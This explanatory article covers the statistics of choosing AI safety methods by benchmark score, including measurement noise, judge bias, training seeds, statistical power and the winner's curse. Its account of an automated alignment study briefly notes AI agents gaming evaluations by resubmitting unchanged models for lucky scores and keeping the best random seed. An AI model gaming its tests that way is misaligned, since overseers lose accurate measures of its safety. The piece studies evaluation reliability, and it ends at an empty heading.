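# Selecting automated experiments on a safety metric: how the gap between score and actual safety grows with the number tried

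## Choosing among many candidate methods by a safety score

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a new training method, trains a model with it, tests whether the model now lies or flatters less, and then tries something else. An AI agent that runs this loop by itself is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). AARs can do this on a larger scale than any human team.

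In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic assigned teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one kind at a time. Each agent reads a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of what the team has tried so far, then proposes a training method and writes a program for it. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the program trains a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator tests the trained model on three to five public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and posts the result. The agent reads the result and starts again, for up to 48 hours. The top method for each problem was the best of roughly 150, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the maximum of many noisy evaluations tends to be too high.

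How much the winning score overstates safety depends on how many methods the agents tried and what kinds of errors the test makes. The *target* is the safety property people want, such as how rarely a model deceives anyone in real use. The *safety score* is the number an evaluation produces, used as a proxy for the target. A *candidate* is one method together with the model it produces. *Best-of-n selection* means scoring n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The *gap* is the winner's score minus its target value, in the same units.

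Developers have to rely on a proxy because they cannot measure an AI's actual safety directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that developers cannot safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Developers instead have to test honesty in made-up situations, or study weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Anthropic acknowledges this in its summary of the agent study, calling evaluations of this kind "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

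Economists met the same problem much earlier. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a search like the one above, the target is the score. Neither version describes how badly the measure fails or how soon.

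### What a score consists of

Sycophancy makes a convenient case. It is a model's tendency to give way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A typical test asks a factual question, lets the model answer, has a scripted user object, and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. Suppose that an untrained model caves in 30% of such exchanges. One of the agents' candidates goes through a test of 400 questions and caves on 96 of them, or 24%, so its score is an improvement of 6 percentage points. Suppose also that an all-seeing observer, who could follow this model through its whole working life, would find a true improvement of only 2 points. The other 4 points are error, and they can come from two different places:

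score = target + systematic error + measurement noise

6 = 2 + 1 + 3

Measurement noise is the part that changes when somebody reruns the test with new questions or new samples of the model's answers. These 400 questions happened to suit this model, which would have caved more often on another 400 of the same kind. Language models also answer somewhat randomly, so a model can hold firm on a question in one try and cave on it in the next. Some of the agents in the Anthropic study tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, though any increase was pure noise.

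Systematic error persists when a test is rerun, because the test measures something slightly different from the target. Sycophancy tests have a lot of it. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question many times before any pushback, to measure how sure it was of its answer. On a set of economics questions, Mistral 3.2 24B switched to the user's suggestion 19.8% of the time overall, but only 13.5% of the time on questions where it had given the same answer at every attempt. The overall rate is higher partly because the model was unsure of some answers. A training method that only taught the model more economics would therefore lower its sycophancy score without making it less deferential.

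A model that has learned to distrust all users will also score very well on a test in which the scripted user is always wrong, but most people would not consider it improved. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, a 2025 paper, checked for this distrust by having the user tentatively suggest the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had got wrong. It concludes that simply training models to be sceptical of users can lead them to reject true information.

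A systematic error can change which candidate wins only if it differs between candidates. If a clumsy question format made every candidate give in to a user's objection ten points more often, the ranking would stay the same. When the error varies, selection can favour a candidate whose safety the test overstates. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found errors that varied between models when they audited a sycophancy benchmark called SycEval. In some of its scripts the user names an alternative answer, and in others the user only objects. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points, depending on the model and the test format. When they moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question, caving rose by 19.0 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 points in another, on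 the same 36 questions. The sample is small, and they do not treat the 19-point rise as a confirmed effect by itself, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

### What a fresh test can remove

If the winning candidate is then tested on 400 new questions of the same kind, the 3 points of noise vanish on average, because these questions played no part in its selection and chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. The 1 point of systematic error remains, because the scripted user is still always wrong and the scoring rule has the same blind spot. The expected score on the new test is therefore 3, against a true improvement of 2. A test of 40,000 questions would measure the 3 very precisely but would not bring it closer to 2.

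A fresh evaluation needs new questions as well as new answers. NIST's *New Report* on the statistics of AI evaluation, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Rerunning the same 400 questions only produces new answers, so a candidate that won because the questions suited it keeps that advantage on every rerun.

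To detect the systematic part of the gap, a team needs a different test, with other scripts and preferably another grading method. This works only to the extent that the two tests have different flaws. If the user is always wrong in two sycophancy benchmarks, both will give high scores to a model that never defers to the user.

### Lucky training runs

Training also involves chance. A *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, which determines, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training examples. Running the same method with different seeds produces models that really do behave differently. For example, a method might lower caving by 1 point on average over many seeds, while one particular run produces a model with a true improvement of 2 points.

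The extra point is a real gain if the team deploys that very model, but it is error if the team keeps only the method, because the benefit of a lucky seed does not carry over to a newly trained model. Chen and colleagues keep only the method when they apply their agents' methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, so for their purpose a lucky seed is noise. Only retraining with new seeds would expose it, because the model from the lucky run would also pass a fresh set of test questions.

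Agents have discovered on their own that they can raise a score by trying many candidates and keeping the best. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model from the best one, and used it to train the next generation. Each selected model could pass on a real advantage, but that advantage was specific to the model, and its score also included any luck on the test, so the result was very weak evidence about the training method.

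### A score that flatters and a target that falls

"Divergence" between score and safety can mean that the gap between them grows, or that safety falls as the score rises, and the two call for different responses. Suppose a search over ten candidates gives a winner with a score of 5 and a true improvement of 2, while a search over a hundred gives a winner with a score of 8 and a true improvement of 3. The gap has grown from 3 points to 5, so quoting the winner's score in a safety report is more misleading after the longer search. But the longer search was still worth running because it found a safer model. The team needs to adjust the score downward when estimating the true improvement.

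Suppose instead that the winner of the longer search scores 8 and has a true improvement of 1. The score has risen while the true improvement has fallen, which is *overoptimization*. Discounting the score does not help much, because the team has picked the wrong model. The team should have stopped sooner or used another test.

The literature on Goodhart's law makes similar distinctions under other names. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that people push until "further optimization is ineffective or harmful". In its simplest case, called regressional, the score equals the goal plus random noise. A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high goal value and a lot of positive noise, so its goal value is predictably lower than its score. This happens with any inexact metric, but if the noise is well-behaved, the gap is the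 only harm. The other cases can do more damage. In the extremal case, selection reaches candidates for which the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. For example, caving less might go along with better judgement among ordinary candidates, while the candidates that hardly ever cave simply ignore objections.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the metric further is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the score becomes less informative about differences among the top candidates but the goal keeps improving. Overoptimization corresponds to the strong law, while a widening gap between score and goal can occur in all three cases.

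### The sycophancy example in numbers

In this example, every candidate is a method for reducing sycophancy in the same chat model. The team deploys the winning model itself, so seed luck counts towards the target. The three parts of the score are independent and have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with an average of zero. The standard deviation (SD) measures the typical size of each part, and about two thirds of candidates fall within one SD of the average.

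| Part of the score | SD across candidates | On 400 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| True improvement (target) | 2 points | stays |
| Systematic error | 1 point | stays |
| Measurement noise | about 2.3 points | changes |

With 400 test items and a failure rate near 30%, the noise in a score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.023, which is slightly larger than the real differences the search is meant to find.

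A rate near 30% is realistic. Gupta and colleagues measured 35.6% for the small model Qwen3-4B in free-form answers, and the seven models that Guo and colleagues tested switched answers between 12.6% and 31.3% of the time on average, depending on the subject. The benchmarks in the Anthropic study average around 200 test examples each, with several benchmarks per problem, so 400 questions is an ordinary size. The 1 point of systematic error is the least certain number. The audit of SycEval found that changing the template could shift a single model's result by tens of points, and that the size of this shift also differed by tens of points between base models. Only differences in the shift between candidates matter here, and candidates that start from the same base model presumably share most of it.

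Two further assumptions simplify the calculation. The first is that the average candidate produces no improvement, which fits a search that has already found the easy gains. A higher average would raise every score and every target value equally and leave the gap unchanged. The second is that the team knows the untrained model's failure rate exactly. In practice that rate has some error, but the error shifts every measured improvement by the same amount, so it cannot change which candidate wins.

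Under these assumptions, a candidate's expected true improvement rises linearly with its score. Trying more candidates therefore gives a better winner on average, while the gap between the winner's score and its true improvement widens slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n. Overoptimization cannot occur in this version of the example, because it requires extreme errors to be much more common than in a normal distribution, or errors to grow as the target gets worse.

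## How noisy language-model safety tests are

In the sycophancy example, a score from 400 questions has measurement noise of about 2.3 points. That number comes from a textbook formula, which covers only the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. The AI judge that grades the answers, the model's training run and the software that runs the test can also shift a score. Researchers measured each of these effects in 2025 and 2026, and some were several times larger than 2.3 points.

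### The draw of questions

Score each exchange 1 if the model caves and 0 if it holds firm, and let p be the chance that it caves on a randomly chosen question. The average score is then p. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent questions add up, so the number of caves in N questions has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing that number by N turns it into a rate and divides the variance by N². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would show over endlessly many questions of the same kind:

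standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.3 × 0.7/400) ≈ 0.023

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so on a 400-question test, a model whose true rate of caving is 30% will usually score between 25.5% and 34.5%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

Current advice on error bars for language-model tests largely comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted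 for this grouping, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Sycophancy tests have the same structure if they run each fact through several scripts. If the 400 items are 100 facts in four scripts each, and results for the same fact correlate at 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the standard error rises from 2.3 points to 3.6.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. Rephrasing could change that chance by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would answer harmfully about once in a million tries. For one rewording of it,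 the estimate was 19%. That was the worst of the 25 versions, so the typical shift is smaller. The high estimates do seem to be real, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each request, so the same test written by someone else could give a different rate.

### Random answers

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often models' answers to the same questions change. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each word.) An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. At temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most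 likely next word, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences on graphics processors and inconsistency in the judge.

These rates overstate the noise in an ordinary pass-or-fail test because they count a move from refusal to partial answer as a change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

The binomial standard error of 2.3 points already includes the randomness of the model's answers. If a model always caves on a fixed 30% of questions and never on the rest, rerunning the same 400 questions gives the same score, and all the noise comes from which questions are in the test. If a model instead has a 30% chance of caving on each question, the choice of questions doesn't matter, and all the noise comes from the randomness of its answers. The standard error is 2.3 points in both cases.

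Real models lie somewhere between, and where they lie determines what repeated sampling can achieve. If a team asks each question K times and averages the results, the variance of the score, as Miller derives it, is

(variance between questions + variance within a question/K)/N

In one worked case, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets right to ones it always gets wrong. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new questions reduces the contribution from both the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. It can also make the model get each question either always right or always wrong, which in one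 example triples the variance between questions.

Searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) are especially prone to lucky results, because they keep whatever worked. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), an attack's measured success rate can drop sharply as the number of successes required rises from one to ten, since some prompts worked only by chance.

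### The judge and its instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of the judge's instructions alone. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same stored answers under 12 prompts that all defined harm the same way. The prompts differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim analysis or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

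DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 judge prompts, a spread more than ten times the binomial standard error. Every prompt graded the same answers, so neither question sampling nor randomness in the model's answers contributed to the spread. Rewording a prompt within one combination moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. Other models were steadier, and GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points. Much of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the benchmark. Their rates swung by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the next most sensitive category. DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest under nearly every prompt, but the models in between changed places. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so it is unknown which prompt was most accurate.

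Zhang also ran each prompt only once per answer, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from the judge giving different verdicts on identical prompts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated this variation from the effect of rewording. They gave 25 judges 880 items four times each, twice with one wording and twice with another, and counted only the disagreement between wordings that exceeded the disagreement between identical copies. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judge had to give a rating from 1 to 5. The tasks concerned qualities such as factual accuracy and the coherence of summaries, so the effect may be a different size for safety.

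More questions will average out a judge's random slips, but they do nothing about a steady tendency to misread answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe that tendency with two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the test reports:

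measured rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, a model that caves 30% of the time measures 34% and one that caves 27% of the time measures 31.6%, so a real improvement of 3 points appears as 2.4. The ranking becomes less reliable when the judge's error rates differ between candidates. If one candidate learns an evasive style and the judge catches only 80% of its caves, its measured rate falls from 34% to 31% even though it still caves 30% of the time. That 3-point drop is larger than the typical real difference between candidates in the example.

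Judges can be much less accurate than this. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used WildGuard, a classifier that often misses refusals on jailbreak prompts, to grade the answers of 150 small models. WildGuard's labels implied that the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time, but an audit of the labels lowered this figure to 27.8%.

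Feng and colleagues correct for such bias by estimating the judge's two error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers, then widening the margin of error to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In the 30% example, their formula gives a standard error of about 3.8 points on the true rate with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The human labels alone would give 4.6. Another million judge labels would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the human labels. The correction holds only for the kind of answers that people labelled, so a candidate with a new style of answering needs its own labels.

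### The training run

Chang and colleagues measured how much the training seed changes a model's real safety. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, using a different random seed for each model. They then put two copies of each model through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. Each of the 150 resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, which leaves little noise from the test itself.

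A single model's average failure rate typically differed from its mixture's average by 3.44 points. The mixtures' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so a researcher who trained one model per mixture would have ranked a pair of mixtures in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because each mixture's reference average was taken over six models, including the one being compared. With three pretraining runs per mixture, the typical difference fell to 1.99 points.

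Candidates in an automated search usually start from one base model, so only the seed of the later training varies. In the same experiment, the order of the safety-training examples accounted for 19% of the variance between models, which works out to very roughly 2 points. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a larger effect in some settings. They trained two small models further on harmless instruction data, with five seeds per setting, and tested the results on 440 harmful requests. In the setting with the widest spread, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, which is not typical of the many settings tested.

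A team that keeps only the method also has to count variation between seeds as noise. With 2.3 points from the test and 2 from the seed, the total noise is √(2.3² + 2²) ≈ 3.0 points.

### The test software

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, traced changes in safety scores to software details unrelated to safety. Their main case was Agent Security Bench, which gives an AI agent, such as a simulated financial analyst, a task and some tools, adds an attacker's tool that carries a malicious instruction, and counts how often the attack succeeds. The benchmark's code stores the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. The order the agent sees depends on Python's *hash seed*, a number Python picks at random each time it starts. Some agents favour whichever tool comes first, so the seed can change the score.

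For all seven open-weight agents in the main experiment, rerunning the 400 test cases with the same hash seed reproduced every verdict. A new hash seed changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts. The attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in the two directions largely cancelled out, but many defences lower it by no more than that. One defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another.

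Fixing the order of the tools makes the results repeatable but doesn't make them accurate. Alphabetical sorting puts every attacker's tool first, because only the attackers' tools have capitalised names. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded with the list in that order and 118 when it was reversed. The way a benchmark handles crashes can distort a score even more. When the model server rejected every request, the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%, the same score as a model that resisted every attack.

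Bounite and Iklassov recommend shuffling the tools separately for each test case with a recorded random key, and averaging over several keys. With this shuffling, tool order adds about 1.3 points of noise to a single run of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 points to an average of eight runs. They also score crashed runs as inconclusive.

### Errors that more questions leave in place

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a team that keeps only the method, the example has 2.3 points of noise from questions and answers, about 2 from the training seed and 1 point of systematic error, for a total of √(5.3 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.2 points. Using 40,000 questions, a hundred times as many, cuts the first part to 0.23 points but the total only to about 2.2, a reduction of less than a third.

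| Source of error | Do more questions reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes | Varied wordings, fewer near-duplicates |
| Random answers | Yes | Several answers per question |
| Judge's random slips | Yes | Judging each answer more than once |
| Judge's bias | No | Human labels |
| Training seed | No | More training runs |
| A fixed tool order | No | A random order for each test case |

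### Power and the minimum detectable effect

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a given size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. Both depend on what counts as detection. Usually, an observed difference counts as detected if one at least as large would arise less than 5% of the time when the two models were equally good.

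If two models with similar failure rates each answer their own N questions, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/N). It passes the 5% rule when it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all measurements would fall short, and it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of them to pass. An improvement of 3 points from a rate of 30% must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

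N = 2.80² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7/0.03² ≈ 3,700

questions per model. (The exact number is nearer 3,550, because a rate of 27% has a slightly smaller variance.) With 400 questions per model, the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points, and the test would notice a 3-point improvement only about 15% of the time. Things are a little better in the running example, where the team knows the untrained model's rate exactly and only one score is noisy. Even there the minimum detectable effect is 6.4 points, and fewer than one candidate in a thousand is that good.

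Fewer questions are needed when both models answer the same ones, because a question that is easy or hard for both adds nothing to the difference between them. For a given gain, the number needed depends on how often the two results differ. If the new model holds firm on 12% of the questions where the old one caved, and caves on 9% where the old one held firm, the net gain is 3 points, and detecting it takes about 1,800 questions. If the two figures are 6% and 3%, the gain is the same but about 780 questions are enough. Candidates that share a base model probably agree on most questions, so pairing should help considerably in an automated search. The running example ignores this and gives every candidate the full 2.3 points of noise, as if each had its own questions.

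Sampling several answers to each question also raises statistical power. In an example from Miller with 198 shared questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Bounite and Iklassov checked the power of their tests by adding an artificial 3-point defence effect to their data. For Llama-3.1-8B, a standard paired test on single runs detected the effect 29.5% of the time. A test comparing the average of six runs with the defence to the average of six runs without it, with tools randomly ordered in each run, detected it in all 2,000 trials. A test they had fixed in advance then confirmed a drop of about 4.8 points from the defence that repeats the user's task. These results apply to the benchmark's 400 cases and do not show whether the defence would work against other attacks.

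Claims about a training method need a similar calculation for the number of training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times with different seeds and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of reasoning in Greek. They estimated the error from sampling 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points, well below the 7.7-point gap between their best and worst runs. To detect a 6.3-point effect with 90% power, they would have needed about 11 runs per method, and for a 3.2-point effect about 40, which they lacked the resources to run. These numbers are crude because they rely on a spread estimated from only three runs. They also assume a single planned comparison, and a sweep over hundreds of candidates needs stricter thresholds.

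### Failures too rare to show up

The binomial formula is uninformative when a test records no failures, because it then gives a standard error of zero. It is better to calculate an upper bound on the true rate. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N. A test of 400 questions without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.75%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

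A model that fails once in 10,000 exchanges has a 96% chance of completing a 400-question test without a failure. A model that fails ten times as often has a 67% chance. The two will usually get the same score, which makes it hard to select the safer one.

Many models that look safe still fail on rare occasions. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

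Sampling on that scale is expensive, so they estimate rare rates by *importance sampling*. They first make an unsafe variant of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the variant and have a judge pick out the harmful answers. Each of these counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

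estimated rate = average over samples of (probability under the original/probability under the variant) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and a variant pushed toward harmful answers gives one every second time. Among 500 samples from the variant, about 250 are harmful. Each is weighted by roughly 1/5,000, because the variant gives harmful answers 5,000 times as often, and dividing the weighted total by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers. The estimate is reliable only if the variant fails in the same ways as the original, so the method tunes the strength of the push and mixes the original model back in to keep the two close.

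The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check is weak at the lowest rates, because a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears only about once in 10,000 samples. Even ten failures leave a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so at the lowest rates the comparison includes only requests where one happened to appear. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

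The method needs access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a later paper on rare failures of AI agents, points out that it also depends on samples that already show the failure. The method is therefore better suited to known kinds of harm than to failures nobody has seen yet.

Estimates for individual requests can also help forecast the risk from untested ones. If a share F of requests carries a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and 1,000 new requests, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, and entirely new requests would be harder to predict.

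When failures are very rare, the judge's accuracy matters more than the number of samples. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 exchanges and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is then about 1.01%, and about 99 of every 100 recorded failures are false alarms. Halving the model's true failure rate would lower the measured rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

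## Why the best of many candidates scores higher than it is

A single candidate's score is right on average, apart from systematic error. The highest of a hundred scores is usually too high, because a candidate is more likely to finish first if noise raised its score.

This effect has two names. The *winner's curse* comes from auctions of oil-drilling rights, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell analysed in 1971. Each company estimates how much oil lies under a tract, and the highest bid tends to come from a company that overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens to a decision maker with no rivals. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the *optimizer's curse*. AI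 researchers mostly say "winner's curse" for both.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an SD of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. This overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it is 0.54 when the true values are one SD apart and 0.07 when they are three SDs apart. (The original article gave 0.22 for the first of these because of a simulation error.) Candidates in the sycophancy example are close together by this standard, since their true improvements have an SD of 2 points and the noise has an SD of 2.3.

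The larger of two scores is half their sum plus half the distance between them. If both candidates are equally good, the noise in the sum averages out, so the higher score is too high by half the average distance. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, derives a formula for this excess, √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2π), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the SDs of the noise in the two scores. For two equally good models tested on 400 questions each, it is 1.3 points on average. Four times as many questions would halve this excess.

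### The winner's expected score

A candidate's score is S = T + E + N, where T is the target value, E is systematic error and N is measurement noise. Because the three parts are independent and normal, the score is normal too. In the example, its variance is 4 + 1 + 5.25 = 10.25, so its SD, σ, is 3.20 points.

Each score is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD σ, so the winner's expected score is σ × c(n), where c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, SD 1).

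The next step is to find how much of that score is real. A candidate with score s has an expected target value of (σ_T²/σ²) × s, where σ_T² is the variance of the target. This holds because the remainder, T − (σ_T²/σ²) × S, is uncorrelated with S, and for jointly normal variables that makes it independent of S. The team picks the winner by score alone, so the remainder averages zero for the winner just as it does for every other candidate. Multiplying the two results gives

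winner's expected target = c(n) × σ_T²/σ

The same argument works for the other two parts, with their own variances in place of σ_T². The expected gap is therefore c(n) × (σ_E² + σ_N²)/σ.

No simple exact formula exists for c(n), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference, tabulates it for up to 200 draws. The value of c(n) grows very slowly. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds a large value x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the highest of n draws tends to lie near the point that only about one draw in n is expected to exceed. Setting n × e^(−x²/2) = 1 gives x = √(2 ln n), an approximation that has the right shape but is too high. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, show that it gives 4.29 for 10,000 draws, where the exact value is 3.85, and 5.26 for a million, where the exact value is 4.86. They recommend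 using the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n, which is 3.86 for 10,000 draws.

The table gives the expected results for the sycophancy example, in percentage points. The rows don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| n | c(n) | Winner's score | Target | Systematic error | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
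| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

A team that tries 100 methods and reports the best score would announce an improvement of 8 points, but the model it deploys would cave only 3.1 points less often. More than half of the announced improvement is luck on the test. With a perfect test, the team would have found a model that improved by 5.0 points.

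### A target that rises ever more slowly

The target keeps rising with n, so under these assumptions a longer search finds a safer model on average. Real improvement makes up the same share of the winner's score in every row, 4/10.25 or 39%, because target and gap grow in proportion. But each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less real improvement than the last, with 1.2 points from 10 to 100 and 0.9 from 100 to 1,000. If every candidate takes half an hour of training, as in Anthropic's agent study, going from 100 to 1,000 takes another 450 hours of GPU time. It also widens the gap by 1.4 points.

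Better measurement is often more efficient. Using 1,600 questions per candidate instead of 400 reduces the noise variance from 5.25 to 1.31 and the total SD to 2.51.

| n | Winner's score | Target | Systematic error | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

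With 1,600 questions per candidate instead of 400, the winners score lower and are safer. Testing 100 candidates on 1,600 questions each does as well as testing nearly a thousand on 400 each. The longer test would be the better use of a fixed number of answers even if training took no compute. 160,000 answers would cover either 100 candidates at 1,600 questions, for a true improvement of 4.0 points, or 400 candidates at 400 questions, for 3.7. The systematic part of the gap grows slightly, because with less noise, what the test fails to measure has more influence on which candidate wins.

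In these tables every new candidate brings a fresh set of answers, so the team's information grows with n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a case in which it doesn't. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers then use it to pick the best of many new answers. They prove that if the answers' true values are normal with SD σ, the true gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however many answers the developers pick from. Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit, but only as slowly as c(n) grows with n.

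### Similar candidates and the effective n

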